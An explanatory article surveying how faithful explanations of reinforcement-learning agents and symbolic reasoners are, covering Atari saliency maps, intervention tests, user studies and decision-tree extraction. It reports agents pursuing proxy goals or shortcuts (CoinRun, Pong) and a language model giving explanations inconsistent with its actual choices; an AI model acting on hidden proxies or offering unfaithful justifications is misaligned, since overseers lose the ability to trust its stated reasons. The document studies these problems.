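# Faithfulness of explanations for reinforcement-learning agents and symbolic reasoners

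## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation of an AI system's decision is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the system actually computed. Many explanations are unfaithful. A program can give reasons that sound sensible but had no part in producing its output, and the reader usually has no way of noticing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a judge who receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. They argue that convincing but unfaithful reasons may be the worst outcome in such a case, because the judge's reliance on them has legal consequences.

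The problem differs between reinforcement-learning agents and symbolic reasoners. A reinforcement-learning agent learns how to act from reward, and its computation usually depends on the weights of a neural network, which people can't easily interpret. A symbolic reasoner draws conclusions from facts by applying explicit rules. People can in principle read its steps, but the explanation given to the user may omit some of them or replace them with a tidier argument.

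### Agents and reasoners

At each time step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. If the agent sees only part of the state, what it sees is called an observation. The agent's policy is the function it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of future rewards, usually discounted by delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it at 90 per cent and the one after that at 81 per cent.

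Many agents also compute value estimates. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the two standard ones. The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Some agents choose the action with the highest Q, so the value estimate is part of the decision. In actor-critic agents, one output (the actor) chooses the action, while another (the critic) estimates value and is used to train the actor. An explanation that cites expected reward may therefore be faithful to the first design but not the second.

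A symbolic reasoner starts from facts, such as "port 4 of router R1 has lost its signal", and rules, such as "if both ends of a cable have lost their signal, the cable has a break". It makes an inference by applying a rule to facts that satisfy the rule's conditions and adding the conclusion to its facts. A derivation is a chain of these inferences from the given facts to a conclusion. A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a whole set of constraints, or establishes that none exist. It may try a value, reach a contradiction and backtrack thousands of times, so the short argument a person would want to read can be very different from the search that produced the answer.

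### Faithful, plausible, correct

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with plausibility and correctness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. Correctness is whether its statements about the world are true, whatever the system computed. Suppose a diagnosis program issues this report on a network outage: "Break in the cable between routers R1 and R2. Basis: loss-of-signal alarms at both ends." The same report could be faithful, correct, both or neither.

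| The report is | What the program computed | What happened in the network |
|---|---|---|
| faithful and correct | It read both alarms and inferred a break | The cable has a break |
| faithful but incorrect | It read both alarms and inferred a break | The cable is sound; a software bug set off the alarms |
| unfaithful but correct | It picked the cable with the most past failures and never read the alarms | The cable has a break |
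| unfaithful and incorrect | It picked the cable with the most past failures and never read the alarms | The cable is sound; a software bug set off the alarms |

The operator reads the same text each time, so the report is always equally plausible. A repair crew can check whether the cable is broken, but this doesn't show how the program chose that cable. A correct but unfaithful report is dangerous because the operator learns to trust it, and the program will still name the same cable when another one fails.

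Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also reject better performance by users as evidence, using the example of an invented heat map over the words of a text. The map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation is highlighted, and they make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's output.

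Agreement with human-written reference reasons is also a poor test of faithfulness, for a related reason. A faithful account of a bad decision should disagree with them. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a language-model policy decides whether to act or abstain and states which type of action the situation calls for. The stated type matched the reference label at a rate of 0.378 before reinforcement learning, 0.425 after training for accuracy and 0.474 after training with a faithfulness objective. This rise is evidence only that the explanations became more correct, and the paper does not count it as a gain in faithfulness.

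### Behaviour and mechanism

An explanation can be faithful to a system in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it predicts what the system does, including on altered inputs. It is mechanistically faithful if it identifies internal steps that cause the output, and interventions on those steps confirm that they do. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input, a game state or an internal activation to see whether the output changes. For example, two programs might multiply small whole numbers, one by repeated addition and the other by looking up the answer in a stored table. The explanation "it adds seven six times" correctly predicts the output of both programs for six times seven, but it describes only how the first one works.

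*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this distinction under slightly different names, using "explanatory" in place of "mechanistic". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) turns it into a measurable requirement that each component the explanation covers can be rebuilt from the explanation alone, with an error no larger than a chosen tolerance. Being able to rebuild all the components is enough to rebuild the behaviour of the whole, but the reverse does not hold. Whether an explanation meets the requirement also depends on the inputs used to measure the error, and one that holds on everyday data may fail under intervention.

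*STACHE* (2025) treats the agent as a black box. Given a game state, it searches exhaustively for the connected region of states in which the agent's action stays the same, and for the smallest changes that alter the action. The result is exact, and the paper describes it as having 100 per cent fidelity to the agent's "actual logic". This slightly overstates the result, because the search establishes exactly what the agent does around that state but not how it chooses its actions. A lookup table with the same boundaries would yield the same explanation.

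Researchers use "behavioural" in different ways. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) study driving models that write out their reasoning before they steer. They use the word only for what can be judged from recorded reasoning and actions, without intervention. They show, under idealised assumptions, that a mechanistically faithful model must produce reasoning consistent with both the scene and the manoeuvre. But consistent reasoning does not prove that a model is mechanistically faithful, because the model could compute its steering without using the text. The decisive test would be to replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning and see whether the car turns.

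### The key and the door

A toy example shows why ordinary observation cannot settle such questions. An agent moves about a grid and earns a reward for reaching the square in front of a door. In every training level, that square also contains a key. Training yields two agents, one that computes the door's position and walks there, and another that computes the key's position and walks there. Both agents take the same paths and earn the same returns.

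When the key is in its usual place, "it goes to the door" and "it goes to the key" each predict every move of both agents. Most people would find the door explanation more plausible, since the designer had the door in mind. When the key is moved to the far corner, the agent that tracks the key walks to the corner, while the other still walks to the door. Each explanation is therefore faithful to one agent and false of the other, which no number of extra levels with the key in its usual place would have shown.

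*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal (here, the key) is also optimal for the true goal (the door). Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training accepts any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that pursues the proxy can then pass if the share of training levels that are distinguishing is at most ε. A high score is therefore weak evidence about which goal an agent is pursuing.

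An intervention can separate two explanations of an agent's behaviour only if they predict different results, so somebody has to think of the rival explanation first. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. This refutes "it goes for the coin", but at least two explanations remain: "it moves right" and "it goes to the wall at the end of the level". They then made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases in which it got that far, which favours "it moves right". In a maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, which favours "it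 goes for the colour" over "it goes for the shape".

### Families of test

Nobody has a record of a neural network's true reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. It is more useful to ask which claims each family of tests could refute.

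One family of methods relies on a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree trained to imitate the complex one. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two models give the same output. Low fidelity shows that the surrogate describes the complex model's behaviour poorly, but high fidelity does not show that the two reason in the same way. For example, a tree that branches on the door's position agrees perfectly with the key-tracking agent on inputs from training levels. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the practice of judging surrogates by fidelity to an assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which the tree and the agent violate on those levels.

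Researchers can test a claim about what matters to a decision by changing the input or the game state. For example, a saliency map is a heat map that scores how much each part of an input affects the output. If the map ranks one object highest, a tester can erase that object and see whether the action changes. An unchanged action is evidence against the claim but does not always refute it. An agent that tracks both a key and a door, and can manage with either, will act the same way when one of them disappears.

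Randomising a network's weights tests the explanation method rather than any single explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the heat maps. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps for the randomised network as for the trained one, so their maps cannot reveal what the network has learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, which shows only that their maps depend on the weights in some way. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applies the check to game-playing agents. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites a later finding that the check's outcome depends on the data distribution, and cautions against using the check alone.

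In a simulation test, someone who has read the explanation tries to predict the system's behaviour on new inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict how 18 others would answer slightly altered questions, with and without the others' explanations of their original answers. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

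(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the score is one third. Across 7,000 pairs of questions the models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their explanations carried some information about their behaviour. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose to let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and justified this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve. A score near zero refutes the claim that an explanation helps a reader predict what the system will do. Even a high score does not establish how the system reached its answers, and it depends on which altered inputs the tester picked.

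Testing a claim about mechanism requires intervening on activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a concept from those numbers, can establish that information about the key is present, but not that the network uses it. An interchange intervention can test whether the network does. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defines this as fixing an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input. If the supposed "key position" variable is set to its value from a level with the key on the left, the agent should head left. If it does not, the explanation identifies the wrong variable, or only part of the right one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds that the severity of the intervention is part of the claim, because an explanation that holds when a tenth of the internal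 coordinates are swapped may not hold when half are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that a circuit, a set of components credited with a behaviour, typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in that behaviour. Figures like these support Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

For symbolic reasoners, a second program can also check that every step of a derivation applies a permitted rule to given facts or earlier conclusions. If any step fails, the derivation does not establish the conclusion. A derivation that passes can still rest on a false premise, and the solver may have assembled it after finding its answer by other means. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating "interpretable by design" as a claim that needs the same testing as any other, and this applies to rule systems too.

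### Why agents are harder to explain than classifiers

A classifier takes one input and returns one label, so an explanation can be limited to the features of that input. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) shows why this is not enough for an agent that must pick up a coloured key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, on a grid with some dangerous ice. The agent might step right because it picked up the blue key some time ago, because the blue lock is several moves ahead, or because it trades safety for speed and the short route crosses the ice. A heat map over the current state does not properly capture any of these reasons. Memory adds to the problem, because in the general scheme that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the agent chooses its action from an internal state that it updates after every observation, so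 the cause of an action may no longer be in its current observation.

Explanations that cite a future goal need particular care. "It stepped right in order to reach the lock" may be a good account of why training favoured that step, since training reinforces actions that lead to reward later. As an account of the computation at that moment, it is mechanistically faithful only if something inside the agent represents the lock as a destination. A policy that has merely learned "with blue key, go right" has no such representation. Value estimates are not a safe substitute for evidence of one. In the CoinRun experiment with the permeable wall, the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, yet the actor ran on through. "It went there because it expected the most reward there" would have been false, even though the agent's value estimates seemed to support it.

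An agent's actions also determine which states come next, so small errors in an explanation compound. If a surrogate matches the agent on 99 steps out of 100, and its errors fall independently, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of matching the agent for 100 steps in a row. After the first mismatch it may enter states that the agent never visits, where nobody has measured agreement. Saulières counts only 13 works that explain sequences of interaction, compared with 176 that explain whole policies and 90 that explain single actions, and suspects that this focus comes from work on explaining classifiers, where there is no sequence to explain.

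## Heat maps over the screens of Atari agents

Heat maps came to reinforcement learning from image classification. Researchers have used them mostly on agents that play games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s. A typical agent receives the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and its neural network turns them into one number for each joystick action. The heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of the screen that most affect those numbers. A bright patch over the ball in Pong shows that those pixels affect the network's output, but it does not prove that the agent is tracking the ball.

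### How the maps are computed

A gradient map uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives, so the method is fast. However, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues found in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) that gradient maps of game-playing agents were generally poor and hard to interpret.

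They proposed a perturbation map instead, which smudges one small region at a time. For each location (i, j), they mix the current screen I with a blurred copy of itself, A(I):

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(I) ⊙ M(i, j)

M(i, j) is a mask with values near 1 at the chosen location that fall towards 0 around it, and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The result is the original screen with one smudge. The agent processes both versions, and the location's score is

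S(i, j) = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

where u lists the network's raw outputs for all actions on the original screen and u′ lists them on the smudged one. With two actions, if smudging the ball changes the outputs from (2.0, 0.5) to (1.0, 0.5), the ball scores ½ × 1² = 0.5. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel. Their agents are actor-critic agents, so they also draw a second map from the change in the critic's value estimate.

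To make an object map, a program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored templates, paints over the whole object in the background colour and records how much the action values change (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*).

### Screens the game could never draw

An Atari game draws each screen from its internal state, which includes the position of the ball, the bricks still standing and the score. No state of Pong produces a half-blurred ball, so the network never saw one in training. A high saliency score might therefore mean that the ball's position matters, or only that the blur is unfamiliar. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a grey square would add edges of its own, and they interpret a blur as making the agent less certain where the ball is. That interpretation assumes the network treats blur as uncertainty, which training gave it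 no reason to learn.

*Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) describes two problems that unrealistic inputs cause for heat maps. First, someone can replace a network with another that gives the same outputs on all realistic inputs but different outputs elsewhere. Researchers have used this trick to manipulate the maps of most popular methods, so two systems that behave identically in use can have very different maps. Second, unrealistic inputs can distort tests of the maps. One group had an optimiser search a photograph of a bird for the smallest set of pixels that would keep the label "bird" while the other pixels were random. The chosen pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph. By the usual measure this was an excellent explanation, because so few pixels preserved the label.

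### From a heat map to a claim that can fail

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents and found, in 11 of them, 46 claims about an agent that were based on a heat map. Forty of the claims went beyond describing where the map was bright and proposed a reason for the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was saliency maps from further runs of the game. Some claims would be hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

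Several of the claims come from Greydanus and colleagues, whose Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map was bright over its own paddle but showed almost nothing elsewhere, even over the ball. They inferred that the agent was exploiting the game's determinism with a precise series of moves and had overfitted to this opponent. But the agent had a memory, and the smudge altered only the latest screen, so an agent that remembered the ball's course from earlier screens could produce the same map.

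Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in a fixed form so that they can be tested: a set of objects is salient, therefore the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. The tester then changes the game state in a way that should leave the representation intact and checks whether the saliency changes as the claim implies. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the state directly, so the game itself drew every altered screen. They trained actor-critic agents on two games and computed gradient, perturbation and object maps for each case.

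In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, after which the ball bounces around above them and scores quickly. The heat map was bright over the tunnel, which suggested the hypothesis that the agent had learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. If so, the brightness should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer on the map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well, or mirroring the whole scene, did not restore the original pattern, which indicated that the tunnel's brightness had depended on where it was on the screen.

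The second case concerns Amidar, a game in which the player traverses a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways: they intermittently reset it to zero, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early, but the score's saliency over time stayed close to its original pattern. They also correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency over about 1,000 time steps. The four coefficients for object maps were 0.27, 0.14, 0.04 and 0.12. Those for perturbation maps lay between −0.10 and −0.02, and the reported values for gradient maps were between 0.26 and 0.29. The main text describes all but one of the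 object-map correlations as insignificant, although the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Whether or not they are significant, the correlations are weak, since even a coefficient of 0.29 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation.

Changing the score did change the agent's play, so the map correctly marked those pixels as an influence on the agent. But it could not show how they influenced it, because a harmless change and a disastrous one would have looked much the same on the map.

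The third hypothesis was that Amidar's enemies become salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its saliency on object maps was −0.28 for one of the five enemies, 0.12 for another and close to zero for the rest. (The paper prints −0.298 for one of the rest, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits −0.0298.) When the experimenters moved the enemies nearer or farther away, all five coefficients lay between −0.07 and 0.04. Perturbation maps supported the hypothesis more strongly in ordinary play, where enemies tended to be brighter when they were close, with coefficients from −0.19 to −0.32. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only one still showed a significant effect, with a coefficient of −0.13.

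Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool, not an explanatory one. Their experiments support this, but provide less evidence about the agents than about the maps. In the Breakout and enemy cases, they measured saliency but did not check whether the agent steered the ball towards the moved tunnel or fled from the moved enemy, and it might still do both.

### Five methods on four games

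When a hypothesis drawn from a heat map fails, the map may have been unfaithful, or a person may have misread a faithful one. Huber, Limmer and André make this objection in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, and they replace the human reader with two automatic tests. They trained agents on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Each was a deep Q-network, which picks the action with the highest Q. They then compared five perturbation methods:

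- Occlusion Sensitivity slides a small black square across the screen.
- Noise Sensitivity is the smudging method of Greydanus and colleagues.
- RISE covers the screen with thousands of random masks and averages their effects.
- LIME divides the screen into patches, deletes random combinations of them and fits a linear surrogate to the results.
- SARFA scores a region highly if hiding it lowers the agent's preference for the chosen action while leaving the relative preferences among the other actions alone.

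Huber, Limmer and André first ran Adebayo and colleagues' weight-randomisation check on 1,000 states per game, starting at the output layer. Most methods passed, but Noise Sensitivity's maps changed little when the output layer became random, although this layer has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. The cause was its scoring formula, which takes half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs for all actions. Suppose blurring a region lowers the value of each of four actions by 5. The agent still chooses the same action, but the formula gives the region a score of ½ × 4 × 5² = 50. When the researchers scored only the chosen action, the maps became far more sensitive to the weights. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made little difference. LIME's maps also stayed similar on one of three measures, probably because the outlines of its patches do not depend on the network.

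The second test was input degradation in reverse. It started from a screen that was all black or all random noise and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the screen, in the order given by the saliency map. If the map ranks the pixels well, the network's output for the chosen action should rise early, giving a large area under the curve.

An action's value, Q, combines how good the situation is with how much better that action is than the others. Suppose Pac-Man's three available moves have values of 50, 49 and 48. If uncovering the displayed score raises each value by 5, the choice of move stays the same, but a map computed from Q would still highlight the score. Huber, Limmer and André therefore ran the test twice, once with Q and once with the advantage, which is the action's Q minus the average Q of all actions. In this example, the best move's advantage is 1 both before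 and after the score is uncovered.

The table below shows some of the results with the black starting screen. Each cell lists the area for Q first and the area for the advantage second. LIME uses the SLIC algorithm to draw its patches in these results, and the last column is a baseline of maps filled with random numbers.

| Game | Occlusion | SARFA | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 / 1.23 | 0.83 / 1.70 | 2.47 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.06 |
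| Breakout | 3.16 / 0.02 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 2.13 / 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 / 0.28 | 0.74 / 0.59 | 1.11 / 0.29 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

Occlusion did well at finding the pixels that mattered to the agent's estimate of how good its situation was, and SARFA at finding those that mattered to its choice of action. The displayed score in Pac-Man illustrates the difference, because it is a good sign of how the game is going but a player does not need it to choose a move. The methods other than SARFA frequently highlighted the score, but it was not prominent in any of the SARFA maps that Huber, Limmer and André looked at. LIME was strongest in Breakout.

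This ranking did not hold when the test began from random noise. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps then scored higher on the advantage than any of the five methods. Changing Occlusion's square from black to grey raised its Q result for Pac-Man on the noise test from 0.54 to 2.98, but lowered it on the black test from 3.08 to 0.32, which is worse than a random map. A method did well mainly when it hid pixels in a way that suited the test. The scores may also overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and picked those that did well on this same kind of test within a time limit. They advise deciding first whether the agent's choice or its value estimate needs explaining, and which kind of missing information is meaningful in the game. In Pac-Man, for instance, the background is black, so covering an object with a black square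 amounts to deleting it.

### Hiding information from a Connect Four agent

Wäldchen and colleagues avoid unreal inputs by training an agent to cope with missing information. In Connect Four, two players drop coloured pieces into a grid and try to line up four of their own. During training, the researchers hid the colours of up to half the pieces at random, but the agent always knew which squares were occupied, so it could always make a legal move. Hidden colours are therefore familiar to the agent, and it is clear how to represent them. The agent played worse as a result, winning 66 per cent of its games against a search program that simulated 1,000 games, compared with 94 per cent for an agent trained on full boards.

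They then ran a tournament between saliency methods, with 1,000 games for each pair. On each turn, a method scored the pieces to explain the move the agent would have made with the full board in view. The agent then chose its actual move seeing only the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces. Both sides used the same agent, so a method could do better only by picking more useful pieces. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, finished in the top group with DeepShap, a fast approximation to Shapley scores, and an optimiser that searched directly for pieces that preserved the agent's move. Plain gradients did less well. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, came last, perhaps because the noisy copies are not valid boards.

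A second test used 500 boards on which the agent was at least 90 per cent sure of a winning move. Wäldchen and colleagues treated the three pieces that the move would complete into a line of four as the true reason for it, and counted how many of them each method ranked in its top three. DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation again did well. The optimiser often chose pieces that led the agent to the right move for some other reason, so a method can also win the tournament by supplying useful information that the agent had not relied on. The 500-board test assumes that a network which finds the winning move does so by detecting those three pieces. That is likely, but nobody checked it by intervening on the network's activations.

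Guided Backpropagation succeeded on this test, although it is one of the two methods that failed the weight-randomisation check on image classifiers. The results do not strictly conflict, because they come from different networks and tasks, but relying on only one test would lead to the opposite conclusion from relying on only the other.

### What people conclude from the maps

Even a faithful map is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested whether they do in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, using 133 participants and three Pac-Man agents. One agent learned from the normal game score, another earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third received a large penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants watched short video summaries of each agent. Some participants saw moments drawn at random from play, while others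 saw a varied selection of moments when the choice of action made a large difference to the agent's estimated return. Half of each group also saw a saliency map over the video.

The choice of moments mattered more than the saliency maps. Participants who saw important moments were significantly better at identifying the objects each agent relied on, and more satisfied with the explanation, than those who saw random moments. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to any main measure. There were hints that the maps helped participants describe an agent's strategy in their own words, and helped those who had seen random moments judge which of two agents played better. Most participants did not mention the maps when justifying their answers, and one wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant". Another did not know whether it was better for an agent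 to "look" around the whole board or concentrate on a small area.

Saliency maps did worse in a later study with a harder task. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pacman agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

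| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% |

With 400 answers for each type of explanation, 22.5 per cent is not reliably different from guessing. But the errors had a pattern in that the most common answer after seeing the saliency map was wrong for all four goals. People also did not know that they were doing badly. They marked 188 of their 400 answers as "confident" or "very confident", and only about 24 per cent of those were right.

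The comparison is somewhat unfair to SARFA, which is designed to explain the next action, not a long-term goal. Some participants also said that the explanations or the task confused them. The study does not establish that the maps were unfaithful, because people can misread an accurate map. It does undermine the common practice of asking users whether an explanation helped them, since participants' ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. In both studies, well-chosen footage of the agent playing was most useful, though it does not directly show what the network computes.

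### Maps as a source of hypotheses

The best defence of saliency maps is that they lead researchers to experiments nobody would otherwise have thought of. Without a map, few people would have guessed that an Amidar agent depended on the displayed score. Greydanus and colleagues demonstrated this use early on with a flaw they had planted themselves, so they knew the right answer in advance. They added pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most likely move, trained agents that came to rely on these hints, and found that saliency maps helped non-experts detect this reliance.

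Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to flaws that were not deliberately introduced. They add up the saliency that falls on each type of object over a fixed set of screens and track the totals throughout training. Because the screens stay the same, any change in the totals must come from the network's weights, not from an object's size or sharp edges. In Breakout, deep Q-networks and a related type of agent ended training with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for two types of actor-critic agent. This suggested that the first group would be more vulnerable to a change in the bricks' appearance. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the first group's scores fell almost to zero at some stages of training, while the actor-critic agents played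 as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the wall and the displayed score, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

They had similar success with a version of Pong that contained a second, worthless ball. The agents' maps gave this ball some weight, and when an agent could reach only one of the two balls, it still sometimes went for the worthless one. The main patterns also held under other saliency methods. This is much stronger evidence than a few striking frames, but it is evidence of what the agents relied on, not of how they used it. The agents had never encountered recoloured bricks before, and we can't tell from the collapse what the network was using the bricks for.

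Heat maps also may not suggest the experiment that would reveal an agent's shortcut. In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so an agent can place its paddle by tracking the opponent's. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents that scored highly and had sensible-looking importance maps. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but left it in play, the agents could no longer even catch the ball. The researchers noticed the shortcut with the help of a different kind of agent, which computes named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and chooses its action from those. A heat map can mark the opponent's paddle as important without showing that the agent is using it as a stand-in for the ball.

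All these studies work around the lack of a known right answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) takes a step towards supplying one. Maier and colleagues rebuilt the console so that gradient methods can run through its circuits, and matched the original emulator's memory and screen exactly on 64 games. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, but a plain gradient from joystick to screen is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitesimal push on the joystick does not change it. A map made from this gradient would wrongly imply that the joystick has no effect. Smoothing the position corrected this and put all of the gradient on the cannon. So far Maier and colleagues have explained only the console, whose workings they already knew, and have not ranked saliency methods or examined a trained agent.

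## Decision trees and rules extracted from network control agents

A heat map marks which inputs matter to a decision, but a rule can also state how the decision depends on them, as in "if the buffer holds less than five seconds of video, choose the lowest quality". Rules suit agents whose inputs are already named quantities, as they are for many network controllers. Researchers have extracted decision trees and logical rules from controllers that pick the quality of streamed video, controllers that schedule traffic in a data centre, and controllers that decide which mobile users a radio antenna serves at each moment.

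### Fitting a tree to a policy

A decision tree is a flow chart of tests on the inputs, such as "is the buffer below five seconds?". Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which names an action. The obvious way to get a tree from a policy is to record what the policy does and fit a tree to the record. But the record contains few examples of the unfamiliar states that such a tree reaches after its first mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this problem with an algorithm called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). For a decision tree, it works like this:

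1. Run the policy, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree to them.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the policy for the action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the data and fit a new tree to the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best tree.

DAgger treats all mismatches alike, although some cost far more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights and called the result VIPER. The weight of a state s is

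w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V and Q are the original policy's values and the minimum runs over all actions a. The weight is therefore the return that the worst possible action would lose. Suppose a video buffer is almost empty. The policy's choice, a low bitrate, has a value of 10, while the highest bitrate would stall the video and has a value of 2, so the weight is 8. With a full buffer, the policy's choice is worth 10 and the worst action 9, so the weight is 1. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the first state counts eight times as much as the second. Some policies output only probabilities. For those, VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability in place of Q, and the weights then reflect how strongly the policy avoids its least likely action.

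VIPER's trees earned perfect reward in Pong (with positions as inputs instead of pixels), in a simplified Pong and in a pole-balancing task. Each had fewer than 1,000 nodes, and they were about a tenth the size of DAgger's trees. But VIPER's mathematical guarantee assumes a kind of model that is easier to optimise than a tree, so for trees the procedure is only a heuristic. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that extraction produces poor controllers when no tree approximates the original policy well.

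### Fidelity depends on the states sampled

Bewley, in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, gives a general formula for fidelity:

fidelity = 1 − average of ℓ(f_W(x), f_B(x)) over the test inputs x

Here f_W is the surrogate, f_B is the original model, and ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1. If ℓ is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, this is the share of matching outputs.

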